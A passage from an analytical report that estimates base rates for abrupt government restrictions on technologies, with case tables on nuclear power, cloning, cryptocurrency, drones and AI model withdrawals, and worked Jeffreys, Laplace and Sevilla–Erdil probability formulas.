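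- Italy's Senate voted 81–51 in September 2026 for a law that allows a return to nuclear power. Zampano (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, notes that it does not authorise any reactors. The government has a year to write the detailed rules.
- Taiwan's voters scrapped their "nuclear-free homeland" policy on 28 November 2026, about a year and a half after the last reactor stopped. One plant could restart in two years, according to Wu (2026), in *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy and reopen door to nuclear*.
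- Spain's conservative parties, which support nuclear power, won an election the next day. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) expects them to abandon a plan to close plants that supply about a fifth of the country's electricity, though it adds that the election did not hinge on energy.

Taiwan's phase-out would not have counted as a restriction anyway. Wu explains that it was government policy, not a legal ban, and the state owns the company that ran the reactors. In March 2026, Germany's far-right AfD party proposed restarting reactors there. In June, a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026).

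### Crops, cryptocurrency and geoengineering

*Genetically modified crops* met opposite responses on either side of the Atlantic. In June 1999 five European Union governments said they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no new modified crop until 2004. No single event clearly prompted this. Austria had banned a modified maize in February 1997, within weeks of the EU approving it. This ban was abrupt if the approval was the trigger, but it covered only one product. Since 2015 EU members have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so in at least part of it.

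American campaigners also called for a moratorium on genetically modified crops, but the federal government never imposed one. Voters in Mendocino County, California, banned growing them in 2004. More than 90% of the maize and soya that American farmers plant is now genetically modified.

*Cryptocurrency* is one of the best-documented examples of a technology that people thought unstoppable. In November 2008 Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, argued that governments could shut down centrally controlled networks but that networks with no centre seemed to be holding out. US Senator Joe Manchin called for a ban in February 2014, but the US government did not impose one. China's regulators had already barred banks from handling Bitcoin, and in September 2017 they banned the sale of new digital coins with immediate effect and made the country's exchanges close. In 2021 they extended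 the ban to all trading and to mining, the computing work that keeps the Bitcoin network running.

Officials cited fraud and financial risk rather than a specific event, so China's action against Bitcoin is only arguably abrupt. Bitcoin survived, as Nakamoto had expected. Much of the mining moved abroad, and some continued in China in secret. But the government had made trading illegal for more than a sixth of the world's population.

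*Solar geoengineering* has faced few binding restrictions. In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity treaty made a non-binding request that governments not allow it except for small studies. In January 2023, soon after an American start-up released balloons, Mexico announced that it would ban experiments. This is an arguable case because the announcement was only a promise. Tennessee and Florida have since passed bans.

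Opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe. AI Impacts points out that this evidence is missing partly because opponents have stopped even small experiments. A technology can therefore go unused for decades without a law against it. AI Impacts dates the restraint either from 1974, when somebody first proposed the idea, or from 2006, when the taboo on research broke. Those dates would give 52 or 20 years of exposure, compared with 16 if counted from the 2010 call.

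### Calls for a ban that had little effect

*Nanotechnology* is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Eric Drexler, who popularised it in the 1980s, argued that a country could not safely give it up alone because others would continue. By 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, was calling for a moratorium, and newspapers were writing about "grey goo", an imagined swarm of machines that copy themselves until they consume everything. That December the US Congress authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised against a moratorium in 2004, and no major government imposed one. AI Impacts lists nanotechnology as a possible case of restraint, but the difficulty of building self-replicating machines may be enough to explain why nobody has built them.

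*Consumer drones* alarmed people over privacy and later over airports. In 2013 the city council of Charlottesville, Virginia, called for a two-year moratorium on drones in the state. After drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport in December 2018, Britain widened the no-fly zone around airports within three months, but people could still buy drones and fly them elsewhere. In October 2014 India's aviation regulator barred civilians from flying drones until it had written rules, which took until late 2018. The most likely trigger was a Mumbai restaurant's delivery of a pizza by drone in May 2014. In December 2025 the United States stopped approving new foreign-made models, but that does not count here because officials were worried about where the drones came from.

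*Social media* faced an early attempt at restriction in July 2006, when the US House of Representatives voted 410–15 to make schools and libraries that received certain federal funds block children from social networks. The Senate did not pass the bill. Australia passed the first national ban for under-16s in November 2024 and gave companies a year's notice. Other governments have planned similar limits. No single event prompted the Australian law, so it is not a clear case of an abrupt restriction.

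Governments have often blocked social networks overnight during riots and elections, and Sri Lanka did so after the Easter bombings of 2019. Counting these blocks would add dozens of very abrupt restrictions. They don't appear in the table because governments used them to control information in an emergency, and usually lifted them within days or weeks. Italy's block on ChatGPT also lasted only four weeks, but the regulator objected to how the product itself worked.

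*Autonomous weapons* choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012. In 2015 thousands of AI researchers did the same in an open letter, warning that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pressed ahead. After 13 years of UN talks, no treaty specifically bans or limits these weapons.

The same UN forum had once banned a weapon, the blinding laser, before any army used it. Governments adopted the protocol in October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. Sandberg cites the Red Cross as saying that this was the first advance ban since governments outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. Few armies seem to have wanted blinding lasers, whereas several major powers are already investing in autonomous weapons.

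### Two opposite recording errors

A ban leaves a dated law and usually objections from companies, so historians can find it more easily than a failed call for a ban, which may leave only a press release. Sandberg mentions that members of the US Congress introduced numerous bills against the phonograph and the video recorder, with the music and film industries as major supporters. Few people today would think to list the video recorder as a threatened technology. Omitting such cases inflates the estimated rate of restriction. If the sample below missed ten unrestricted technologies with 30 years of exposure each, adding them would cut the rate by more than two-fifths.

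Maas argues that the record is biased the other way, toward undercounting restraint. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built and the famous failures of arms control better than the weapons that nobody built. Historians may also assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked, when somebody chose to stop developing it. Maas's list of about 160 candidates could therefore be an underestimate.

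People sometimes forget technologies they have used, and ideas that were never built should be even easier to lose. The essay *Technically Lost* describes a printing industry that flourished in the medieval Middle East for about five centuries and vanished so completely that scholars only recently rediscovered it. American weapons engineers forgot how to make FOGBANK, a secret material for nuclear warheads, and had to work it out again in the early 2000s.

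But restraint is hard to distinguish from failure. Maas suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries explain the decline at least as well.

Maas's argument also matters less for counting government restrictions than for counting restraint in general. Most of the missing cases are probably cancelled projects, which do not count here, and a government usually has to publish a rule to bind companies. Secret orders are the main exception. Sandberg notes that a 1952 US law lets officials keep a patent secret on national security grounds, and that this seems to have reduced later work on the inventions. A few abrupt restrictions may therefore be missing, but forgotten calls for a ban are probably a larger source of error for the period since 1970.

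### The sample and its counts

"Yes" means the restriction clearly passes the twelve-month test. "Arguable" means its trigger, binding force or scope is open to dispute.

| Technology | First prominent call | Years to 2026 | Abrupt restriction in any country | Abrupt restriction in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 52 | Arguable: US, 1975 | Arguable |
| CFCs | 1974 | 52 | No | No |
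| Nuclear power | 1975 | 51 | Yes: Germany, 2011 | Arguable: 1979 |
| Encryption | 1991 | 35 | No | No |
| Genetically modified crops | 1996 | 30 | Arguable: Austria, 1997 | No |
| Human cloning | 1997 | 29 | Arguable: UK, 2001 | Arguable: 1997 |
| Nanotechnology | 2003 | 23 | No | No |
| Social media | 2006 | 20 | No | No |
| Solar geoengineering | 2010 | 16 | Arguable: Mexico, 2023 | No |
| Gain-of-function research | 2011 | 15 | Yes: US, 2014 | Yes |
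| Autonomous weapons | 2012 | 14 | No | No |
| Consumer drones | 2013 | 13 | Arguable: India, 2014 | No |
| Cryptocurrency | 2014 | 12 | Arguable: China, 2017 | No |
| Heritable gene editing | 2015 | 11 | Arguable: US, 2015 | Arguable |
| Frontier AI | 2023 | 3 | Yes: Italy, 2023 | Yes: 2026 |
| **Total** | | **376** | **3 yes, 7 arguable, 5 no** | **2 yes, 4 arguable, 9 no** |

The total includes the years after a restriction, because a government can restrict the same technology again, as the United States did with gain-of-function research in 2025. The start dates are judgements, but moving one by a few years makes little difference to the total.

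A ban in one country is enough for a "yes" or an "arguable" in the any-country column, even if the technology continued everywhere else. Germany's reactor shutdowns count there, although France kept its reactors running. The American column covers only federal acts, so it leaves out Germany's shutdowns, Mendocino County's vote and Tennessee's law. Nearly 200 governments could act, which makes a restriction somewhere much more likely than one in a particular country. The any-country figures would therefore greatly overstate the chance of a US federal restriction.

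Including the June 2026 order in the AI row partly repeats the mistake of choosing cases by outcome, because that order made many people interested in how often governments abruptly restrict technologies. Without AI, the sample has 373 years of exposure and two clear cases worldwide, one of them in the United States.

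## Triggers, speed and duration compared

The fastest restriction described so far came one day after its trigger, and the slowest came more than five years after. The table lists the main restrictions in order of this lag. Lags are approximate where the trigger has no exact date or no official confirmation.

| Restriction | Trigger | Lag in days | Notice | Legal route | Main exemptions | Duration |
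|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Amazon's jailbreak report | 1 | None | Export licence | US citizens and permanent residents, on paper | 18 days |
| Rare earths, China, 2025 | US tariffs | 2 | None | Export licence | Other rare earths | In force |
| Oldest reactors, Germany, 2011 | Fukushima | 4 to 8 | Days | Shutdown order, then a law | Newer reactors, for up to 12 years | Permanent |
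| Cloning funds, US, 1997 | Dolly | 9 | None | Funding ban | Private work | Not lifted |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data leak | 10 | None | Data protection order | Users elsewhere | 29 days |
| Cloning a person, UK, 2001 | Court ruling | 19 | 13 days | Criminal ban | Research embryos | Replaced by a broader ban |
| H20 chips, US, 2025 | DeepSeek's model, probably | About 80 | None | Export licence | Other countries | 3 months, then eased |
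| Gain-of-function research, US, 2014 | Laboratory accidents | About 120 | None | Funding pause | Private work; urgent projects | 38 months |
| Civilian drones, India, 2014 | Pizza delivery, probably | About 150 | None | Aviation order | Government flights | 4 years |
| Recombinant DNA, US, 1975 | Berg letter | 225 | None | Grant conditions | Private work | Nearly 4 years, then eased |
| Embryo editing, US, 2015 | First edited embryos | About 240 | 6 months | Limit on FDA spending | Research without a pregnancy | Renewed yearly |
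| Nuclear power, Italy, 1987 | Chernobyl | About 560 | Up to 3 years | Referendum | None | No reactors since 1990 |
| Cloned or edited babies, China, 2021 | He Jiankui's babies | 826 | 2 months | Criminal ban | Research without a pregnancy | In force |
| CFC production, US, 1988 | Ozone hole | About 1,180 | Up to 11 years | Treaty and national rules | Feedstocks; some medical uses | In force |
| CFC sprays, US, 1978 | Molina and Rowland's paper | About 1,360 | 7 months | Product regulation | Essential sprays | Absorbed into the full phase-out |
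| Gain-of-function research, US, 2025 | COVID-19, probably | About 1,900 | None | Funding pause, then a ban | Private work | In force |
| A100 and H100 chips, US, 2022 | None named | – | None | Export licence | Other countries | 6 weeks, then a broader rule |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges, China, 2017 | None named | – | None for coin sales | Financial regulation | Mining, until 2021 | Broadened in 2021 |

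Eleven of the sixteen restrictions with a known or likely trigger came within twelve months of it. The table leaves out triggers that led to no restriction, so this does not mean that triggers usually lead to restrictions. The lags are also probably too short, because people looking for the cause of a sudden order tend to settle on whatever happened just before it. For example, the lag for Britain's cloning Act would be almost five years if it were measured from the Dolly story instead of the court ruling.

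Officials who could act by order, letter or funding decision gave almost no notice. Restrictions that needed a statute, a treaty or a long rule-making process mostly came with months or years of notice.

### Kingdon's window of opportunity

The best-known account of why governments act suddenly comes from political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on the US federal government. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains, Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, in what he called three streams. Officials' attention jumps from one problem to another. Proposals take much longer to develop, because specialists have to circulate and trim them until they look workable and affordable. An election or a change in the public mood can make the people in power more willing to act.

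A major change needs all three at once, during a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them. There is seldom time to write a proposal after a window opens, so the people who succeed usually already have one and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

Kingdon's account implies that a government will act quickly if it has a proposal ready and probably won't act at all if it doesn't. Several of the fast cases fit this account. British ministers had promised a cloning law 15 months before the court ruling. Germany had passed its first nuclear phase-out law in 2002, and the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable. The American cloning bills also fit, since they failed because Congress had proposals and plenty of public attention but no version that both chambers would pass.

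The slow cases are harder to explain as responses to their triggers, but political changes can also open a policy window. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists a change of administration as one cause. That helps explain the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research, which came five years after the pandemic began but less than four months after a new president took office.

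A halt may also need less preparation than Kingdon's account suggests. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) proposes that when a sudden event leaves policymakers uncertain, they fall back on improvised solutions such as the precautionary principle. They can quickly draft a proposal to stop a technology until rules are ready. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research and India's drone ban both came years before the rules meant to replace them.

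Kingdon's account is easy to fit to a case afterwards, because somebody has usually proposed almost anything a government does. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers have applied the theory loosely and defined its terms inconsistently. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, quote a testable version: an issue is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, the three streams are ready and a committed advocate promotes the change. This predicts only what officials will discuss, and Kingdon never extended the theory to what they decide. Later researchers have added a further step, in which a political leader wins a majority through concessions and package deals, and the American cloning bills failed at that step.

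### Birkland's disasters

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska caused highly visible damage and ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, whose effects were hard to see, had less concrete results. Birkland writes in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* that greater damage and more news coverage go with more attention to the problem, but that the internal politics of each field can greatly affect what follows.

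The worst disasters did not bring the fastest restrictions. Only three triggers in the table were disasters in the ordinary sense, and their lags cover almost the whole range: about a week for Fukushima, a year and a half for Chernobyl and five years for COVID-19. The laboratory accidents of 2014 killed nobody, yet the government acted within four months. The Exxon Valdez law came 17 months after the spill, too late to count as abrupt.

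Birkland's point about internal politics holds up better. Fukushima led to sudden shutdowns in Germany, where people had fought over nuclear power for decades, but France kept its reactors running. The point is less useful to a forecaster, who would need to know in advance which kind of politics speeds up a restriction.

### Baumgartner and Jones's stillness and jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that government policy usually changes little but occasionally changes sharply, a pattern they call *punctuated equilibrium*. Their best evidence comes from budgets. If officials adjusted spending in proportion to events, the yearly changes across all programmes would form a bell curve, because many separate influences would partly cancel out.

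Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, plotted inflation-adjusted changes in the sums Congress authorised for each type of programme from 1947 to 2003. They found far more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would contain, but fewer moderate ones.

They then used random numbers to show how this could happen. They made up five indicators of a problem and added them with equal weights, which produced almost exactly a bell curve. Its *kurtosis*, a measure of how common extreme values are, was 2.94, against 3 for a true bell curve. When they gave one indicator 80% of the weight, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. Officials who focus on one indicator miss what the others show, so errors build up until the officials can't ignore them and then overcorrect.

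Rules that make decisions difficult should exaggerate the pattern. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates still until the pressure is great enough to move them suddenly. They scored US government activities on a different kurtosis scale, on which a bell curve gets about 0.12:

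| Activity | Score |
|---|---|
| Executive orders | 0.25 |
| Statutes | 0.25 |
| Budget authority by programme | 0.48 |
| Total yearly spending | 0.54 |

Budgets need the most agreement and change most abruptly, as the theory predicts. Executive orders need only one signature, so they should change more smoothly than statutes, but on this scale they don't. The scores for orders and statutes measure how the government's attention moved between topics, which is only loosely related to how strict any order or law was.

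Slow change can also add up. In *How budgets change*, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) looked for runs of at least four years in which spending on a programme kept moving in the same direction, ignoring one-year reversals. Almost 65% of yearly changes belonged to such runs. Spending on Medicare, the US health programme for older people, grew fairly steadily from $19 billion in 1967 to almost half a trillion in 2014. Spending was just as jumpy within these runs as outside them. The CFC phase-out was similar, with a schedule that tightened for years and a few large steps when members brought the deadlines forward.

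Punctuated equilibrium predicts how changes vary in size but not how many days a government will take to respond to an event. For a forecaster, it mainly implies that years of inaction are poor evidence that a government will never act. The 2025 suspension, for example, followed years without a general halt and covered many more pathogens than the 2014 pause. But no major government has imposed a moratorium on nanotechnology in the 23 years since the first prominent call for one, so a long wait does not guarantee an abrupt restriction. The table cannot show how often long inaction ends in an abrupt restriction because it includes only cases where one occurred.

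### Four possible causes of speed

**Existing legal power** best distinguishes the fast cases from the slow ones. In nine of the eleven restrictions that came within a year, officials used a power they already had, or thought they had, or money they already controlled. Of the five slower restrictions, only the 2025 suspension was imposed this way. The others needed a referendum, a new criminal law, a treaty or, for CFC sprays, a statute that Congress passed more than two years after the scientists' warning.

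The British cloning Act is an exception to this rule, since Parliament wrote and passed a new law in under three weeks. The bill's shortness and both main parties' opposition to cloning a child helped. Officials also leave powers unused. In 1977 they chose not to use a communicable disease law to regulate recombinant DNA because they disliked the precedent, and the European Commission has not yet used its power to have an AI model withdrawn.

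A visible event came before most of the fast restrictions, but many visible events led to little or no restriction. The bird flu experiments of 2011 caused an international row, but the US government took almost three years to halt such work. Dolly was front-page news around the world but never led to a US federal criminal ban. The drone sightings at Gatwick Airport led only to wider no-fly zones. Conversely, the US government stopped Nvidia's chip sales in August 2022 without naming any event.

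**The number of actors** a restriction covers probably matters more for whether people obey it than for how soon it comes. An order is easier to deliver to a few actors. The Fable directive went to one company, and the 2014 pause began with 18 letters to 14 institutions. But governments took years to restrict CFCs, although a handful of companies made most of the world's supply. Those companies could lobby against a rule because they were few and large. India's regulator grounded every civilian drone in a country of more than a billion people with one notice.

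**Little disruption or expense** explains some of the quickest restrictions. Clinton's ban on cloning funds interrupted no known project, and the British Act stopped a procedure that nobody could yet perform. But Germany took only about a week to close reactors that produced a third of its nuclear power, and the H20 letter cost Nvidia billions of dollars. Restricting CFC sprays took almost four years, even though they were fairly cheap to replace.

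Who pays matters more. The officials who signed the H20 letter and China's rare earth controls did not have to cover the costs. Nvidia bore most of the cost of the letter, and foreign factories bore much of the cost of the controls.

Sixteen cases are too few to separate these causes, which often occur together. An "is informed" letter, for instance, both uses an existing power and goes to a single company. Still, the table gives forecasters a reason to consider what officials could do immediately under current law before considering how alarming the next event might be.

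### Halts that end and halts that harden

A halt can end once the immediate worry has passed, or it can become lasting law. The scientists' 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding both ended. The moratoria on human cloning and heritable gene editing mostly became law, as did the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

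Some of these cases fit their groups poorly. The gain-of-function pause lasted three times as long as planned, and the government halted such work again a little over seven years after lifting it, this time as a step towards a permanent funding ban. The nuclear moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, before the treaty was signed.

A planned end date does not reliably show whether a restriction will be brief or lasting. Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors shut for three months, but none restarted. Congress has to renew its clause restricting embryo editing every year, and has done so for more than a decade.

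Restrictions seem to end sooner when someone can say what would make it acceptable to resume. The recombinant DNA pause ended when biologists agreed on containment levels. Italy let ChatGPT return after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and asked users their age, and the Commerce Department released Fable after Anthropic trained a new filter. Nobody has proposed a comparable test for cloning a child, partly because many people have moral objections that no safety measure would resolve.

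Restrictions are also more likely to be reversed when influential people want the activity back. Anthropic and Nvidia had customers waiting, and one department could reverse either restriction without a vote. Cloning had hardly any customers, so Clinton's directive survived although any later president could have cancelled it. The owners of Germany's reactors wanted them running again, but most voters and parties did not.

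AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives reasons to expect most temporary bans to last. When a ban comes up for renewal, the coalition that won it still exists and has the advantage of defending the status quo, while the banned industry has less money to fight renewal. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise argue that governments often continue a policy long after the problem that justified it has eased.

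These arguments fit cloning and German nuclear power well, but not restrictions that end within weeks, before an industry has had time to weaken. AI Impacts' own example is also doubtful. AI Impacts describes the 1974 halt as a temporary ban on all recombinant DNA experiments, but it was a voluntary pause on two types, and most such experiments were free of regulation by 1995.

### Do technologies leap ahead after a ban?

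Some people worry that a temporary ban on AI development would end with a dangerous jump in capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much more powerful models as soon as it ended. Researchers call this stored-up potential *hardware overhang*. AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in the history of other technologies.

The study used a database with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies of technological progress. The researcher examined several hundred graphs in all. A match had to show a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause also had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the later growth had to come from better inputs.

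No graph met all these conditions, but the land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose very fast for two years but never quite reached the old trend, and then progress paused again. Few people were spending much money on record-breaking cars, so a more important technology might have used jet engines sooner.

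Optical cables matched the expected shape better, but their progress paused for a technical reason, since the next generation needed three improvements at once. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress for technical reasons. Alcohol in the United States should have been a good test, since Prohibition lasted from 1920 until its repeal in 1933. The researcher could not find comparable production costs from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

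AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. One is that bans tend to last. Even a short ban can drive away investors and skilled staff, and though the investors may return quickly, the staff may not. A ban can also slow the improvement of whatever the technology depends on. Jet engines improved without racing cars, which were a negligible part of their market, but AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a ban on AI could slow the improvement of chips.

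The study is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because few of the technologies had been interrupted from outside and so could show whether they caught up afterward. Hardly any had gone through a ban that a government later lifted completely. The study gives good reason to doubt that a pause normally leads to a leap, but it provides almost no direct evidence about what follows a ban.

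## Calculating a base rate from the cases

The wider sample has 15 technologies and 376 years of observation. Governments restricted 12 of the technologies under the loosest definition, and the US government restricted two under a strict one. A forecaster can turn such counts into a probability by calculating the share of technologies that governments ever restricted, or the number of restrictions per year of observation.

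### The formulas

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for clear, abrupt US restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| k | Technologies that the government restricted | 2 |
| N | Technologies in the sample | 15 |
| T | Technology-years (one technology under observation for one year) | 376 |
| λ (lambda) | Hazard rate: expected restrictions per technology-year | Worked out below |
| t | Years ahead that the forecast covers | The forecaster's choice |

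The government restricted k = 2 of the N = 15 technologies, so the share is k/N, or 13%. This fraction is unreliable in small samples. If the government had restricted none of the 15, the estimate would be zero, as though a restriction could never happen. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding two imaginary technologies, one restricted and one not. The share becomes (k + 1)/(N + 2), or 3/17, which is 18%.

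The share of technologies restricted doesn't reflect timing, and it counts CFCs, observed for 52 years, the same as AI, observed for three. The hazard rate, λ = k/T, accounts for time by dividing the number of restrictions (k) by the total years of observation across all technologies (T). Here it is 2/376, or about 0.005 restrictions per technology per year.

If restrictions occur at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − exp(−λt), where exp(−λt) is the chance of none. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a NASA guide (Adams 2017), illustrates the formula with land that floods once a century on average. The chance of a flood within ten years is 9.5%, slightly less than ten times 1%, because some decades have more than one flood.

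People often make mistakes when they convert a yearly chance into a chance over a longer period, and they generally underestimate how fast risk builds up. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 63%. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe the temptation to add the yearly chances, which gives 100%, or to average them, which gives 1%.

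When k is small, statisticians often use the Jeffreys estimate, λ = (k + 0.5)/T. Here λ is 2.5/376, or 0.0066, which gives a 0.7% chance of a restriction in one year. The added 0.5 comes from a *prior*, an assumption about the rate that the forecaster makes before looking at the data. The Jeffreys prior is designed to influence the result as little as possible. Combining it with the data gives a gamma distribution of plausible rates, with shape k + 0.5 and rate parameter T. The 95% ranges below cover the middle 95% of this distribution.

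### How far the definition moves the answer

| What counts | k | Share, k/N | Share, Laplace | Chance in one year | 95% range | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any country, any speed | 12 | 80% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7–5.3% | 28% |
| Any country, abrupt, including arguable cases | 10 | 67% | 65% | 2.8% | 1.4–4.6% | 24% |
| Any country, clearly abrupt | 3 | 20% | 24% | 0.9% | 0.2–2.1% | 9% |
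| US, abrupt, including arguable cases | 6 | 40% | 41% | 1.7% | 0.7–3.2% | 16% |
| US, clearly abrupt | 2 | 13% | 18% | 0.7% | 0.1–1.7% | 6% |
| US, clearly abrupt, without AI | 1 | 7% | 13% | 0.4% | 0.03–1.2% | 4% |

The top row does not apply the twelve-month test, so it includes CFCs and Australia's age limit for social media. It excludes encryption because the controls on it existed before the public argument about them.

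The yearly chance is about eight times higher in the top row than in the bottom one, so the table could support both the claim that governments usually restrict technologies thought unstoppable and the claim that they hardly ever do. The arguable cases matter as much as the choice of country. Accepting all of them triples the any-country rate, and whether to accept most of them depends on which event is judged to be the trigger.

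The yearly rates are also inconsistent because they count each technology once, however many restrictions it faced, but include the years after its first restriction. One remedy is to count only the years up to each technology's first restriction. For abrupt restrictions in any country, including arguable ones, that cuts the exposure from 376 years to about 206 and raises the yearly chance from 2.8% to 5%. The strict American figure barely changes, because one of its two restrictions came this year and stopping the count at the other removes only 12 years.

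### AI's own record

A forecaster could instead use only the record for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which gives four years of exposure by December 2026. In that time the US government forced one withdrawal, that of Anthropic's models in June 2026. With k = 1 and T = 4, the Jeffreys estimate is 1.5/4, or 0.375 a year, which implies a 31% chance of another forced withdrawal in the next year.

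That is more than 40 times the strict rate from the wider sample, but the 95% range runs from 3% to 69%, so four years of data rule out very little. The estimate also depends on which orders are counted. Including Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek makes k = 3 and raises the chance of another such order somewhere to 58%.

No government is publicly known to have halted the training of a frontier model. With k = 0, the Jeffreys estimate is 0.5/4, or 0.125 a year, which gives a 12% chance of a halt in the next year. Nearly all of that 12% comes from the prior, since the estimate would be zero without the 0.5 it adds.

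Other priors give different answers. One can apply Laplace's rule here by treating each year as a trial, but a stretch of time has no natural number of trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade is one trial, the rule gives a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance falls to 52%, although nothing about the region has changed. They recommend a formula that does not depend on how the time is divided. After k events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T) raised to the power −(k + 1).

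Like Laplace's rule, their formula gives unprecedented events too high a probability. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* explains that Laplace's rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first period. Few people would have put the chance of a government halting AI training in 2023 that high. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a more general rule in which the forecaster chooses the chance for the first trial. In its simplest form, the chance for the next year is (k + 1)/(1/p + T), where p is the chosen first-year chance. Setting p to 50% gives Laplace's rule.

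| Method | Another forced withdrawal within a year (k = 1) | A first halt to training within a year (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 31% | 12% |
| Laplace, yearly trials | 33% | 17% |
| Sevilla and Erdil | 36% | 20% |
| First-year chance of 5% | 8% | 4% |
| First-year chance of 1% | 2% | 1% |

The three methods in the top rows don't use what happened to other technologies, and they roughly agree about withdrawals. The methods in the bottom rows let a forecaster use that history, and their answers are much lower. Using the 0.4% from the wider sample without AI as the first-year chance would lower the figure for withdrawals to 0.8%. For a halt to training, the choice of prior changes the answer by a factor of twenty, so anyone who quotes a base rate for it should say which prior they used.

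Sevilla and Erdil advise forecasters who start the observation period at the first known event not to count that event, since it was certain to be in the record. The June order creates a similar problem at the end of AI's record, because it drew many people to the question. A forecaster who leaves the order out for that reason returns to k = 0 and 12%.

### Splitting the forecast by trigger

Most of the abrupt restrictions followed a particular event. A forecaster can therefore estimate how likely such an event is and, separately, how likely a government is to respond with a restriction. The chance of a restriction in a year is then:

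(chance of a trigger × chance of a restriction if there is one) + (chance of no trigger × chance of a restriction anyway)

Suppose, for illustration, that a given year has a 30% chance of a serious trigger, and that the chance of a government imposing a restriction is 20% in a year with a trigger and 1% in a year without one. The overall chance of a restriction in a given year is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 6.7%.

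| Change to the illustrative values | Chance in one year |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Chance of a trigger doubled to 0.6 | 12.4% |
| Chance of a response doubled to 0.4 | 12.7% |
| Chance without a trigger doubled to 0.02 | 7.4% |

About nine-tenths of the 6.7% comes from years with a trigger, so a careful estimate of the chance without one is hardly worth the effort. Splitting the rate also shows that the forecast should rise from 6.7% to about 20% on the day of a serious incident, which a single yearly rate would not show.

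The calculation can also expose inconsistent beliefs. Someone who accepts the 31% from AI's own record, but thinks the chance of a trigger in a given year is only 0.3, must also believe that governments respond to practically every trigger. If that seems implausible, either the chance of a trigger is higher than 0.3 or the 31% is too high.

The hardest number to find is the chance that a trigger leads to a restriction, because lists of past restrictions leave out the triggers that didn't lead to one. To estimate it, a forecaster would have to decide in advance what counts as a trigger, collect every such event over some period, and count how many led to a restriction within a year.

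### Why a constant rate may mislead

The formula 1 − exp(−λt) assumes that the rate stays the same from year to year. As Adams puts it in the flood example, the model "has no memory of previous failures". But one government restriction can change the chance of another. An official who has used a power once may find it easier to use again. A restriction can also make the next one less likely if it leads to a permanent policy that officials think is good enough.

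The rate of abrupt restriction in this sample appears to fall over time. In the any-country column, eight of the ten abrupt restrictions came within about four years of the first prominent call for a ban. If we count each technology's years only until its first restriction, those eight occurred in roughly 41 technology-years, or about 20% a year. The other two occurred in roughly 165 later technology-years, or about 1% a year.

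That difference is probably exaggerated. Six of the eight early cases are arguable, and the call for a ban and the ban itself often had the same cause, as when Dolly the sheep prompted both within days. But the pattern is strong enough that a single average of 3% or 5% may be too low for a newly controversial technology and too high for one people have argued about for thirty years.

The rate could also appear to fall without changing for any single technology. Suppose half of all technologies will never be restricted, and each of the others has a 10% chance of being restricted each year. A new technology then has an average chance of 5% in its first year. If it goes ten years without a restriction, it probably belongs to the half that will never be restricted, so its expected chance for the next year drops to 2.6%.

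### Cases that are not independent

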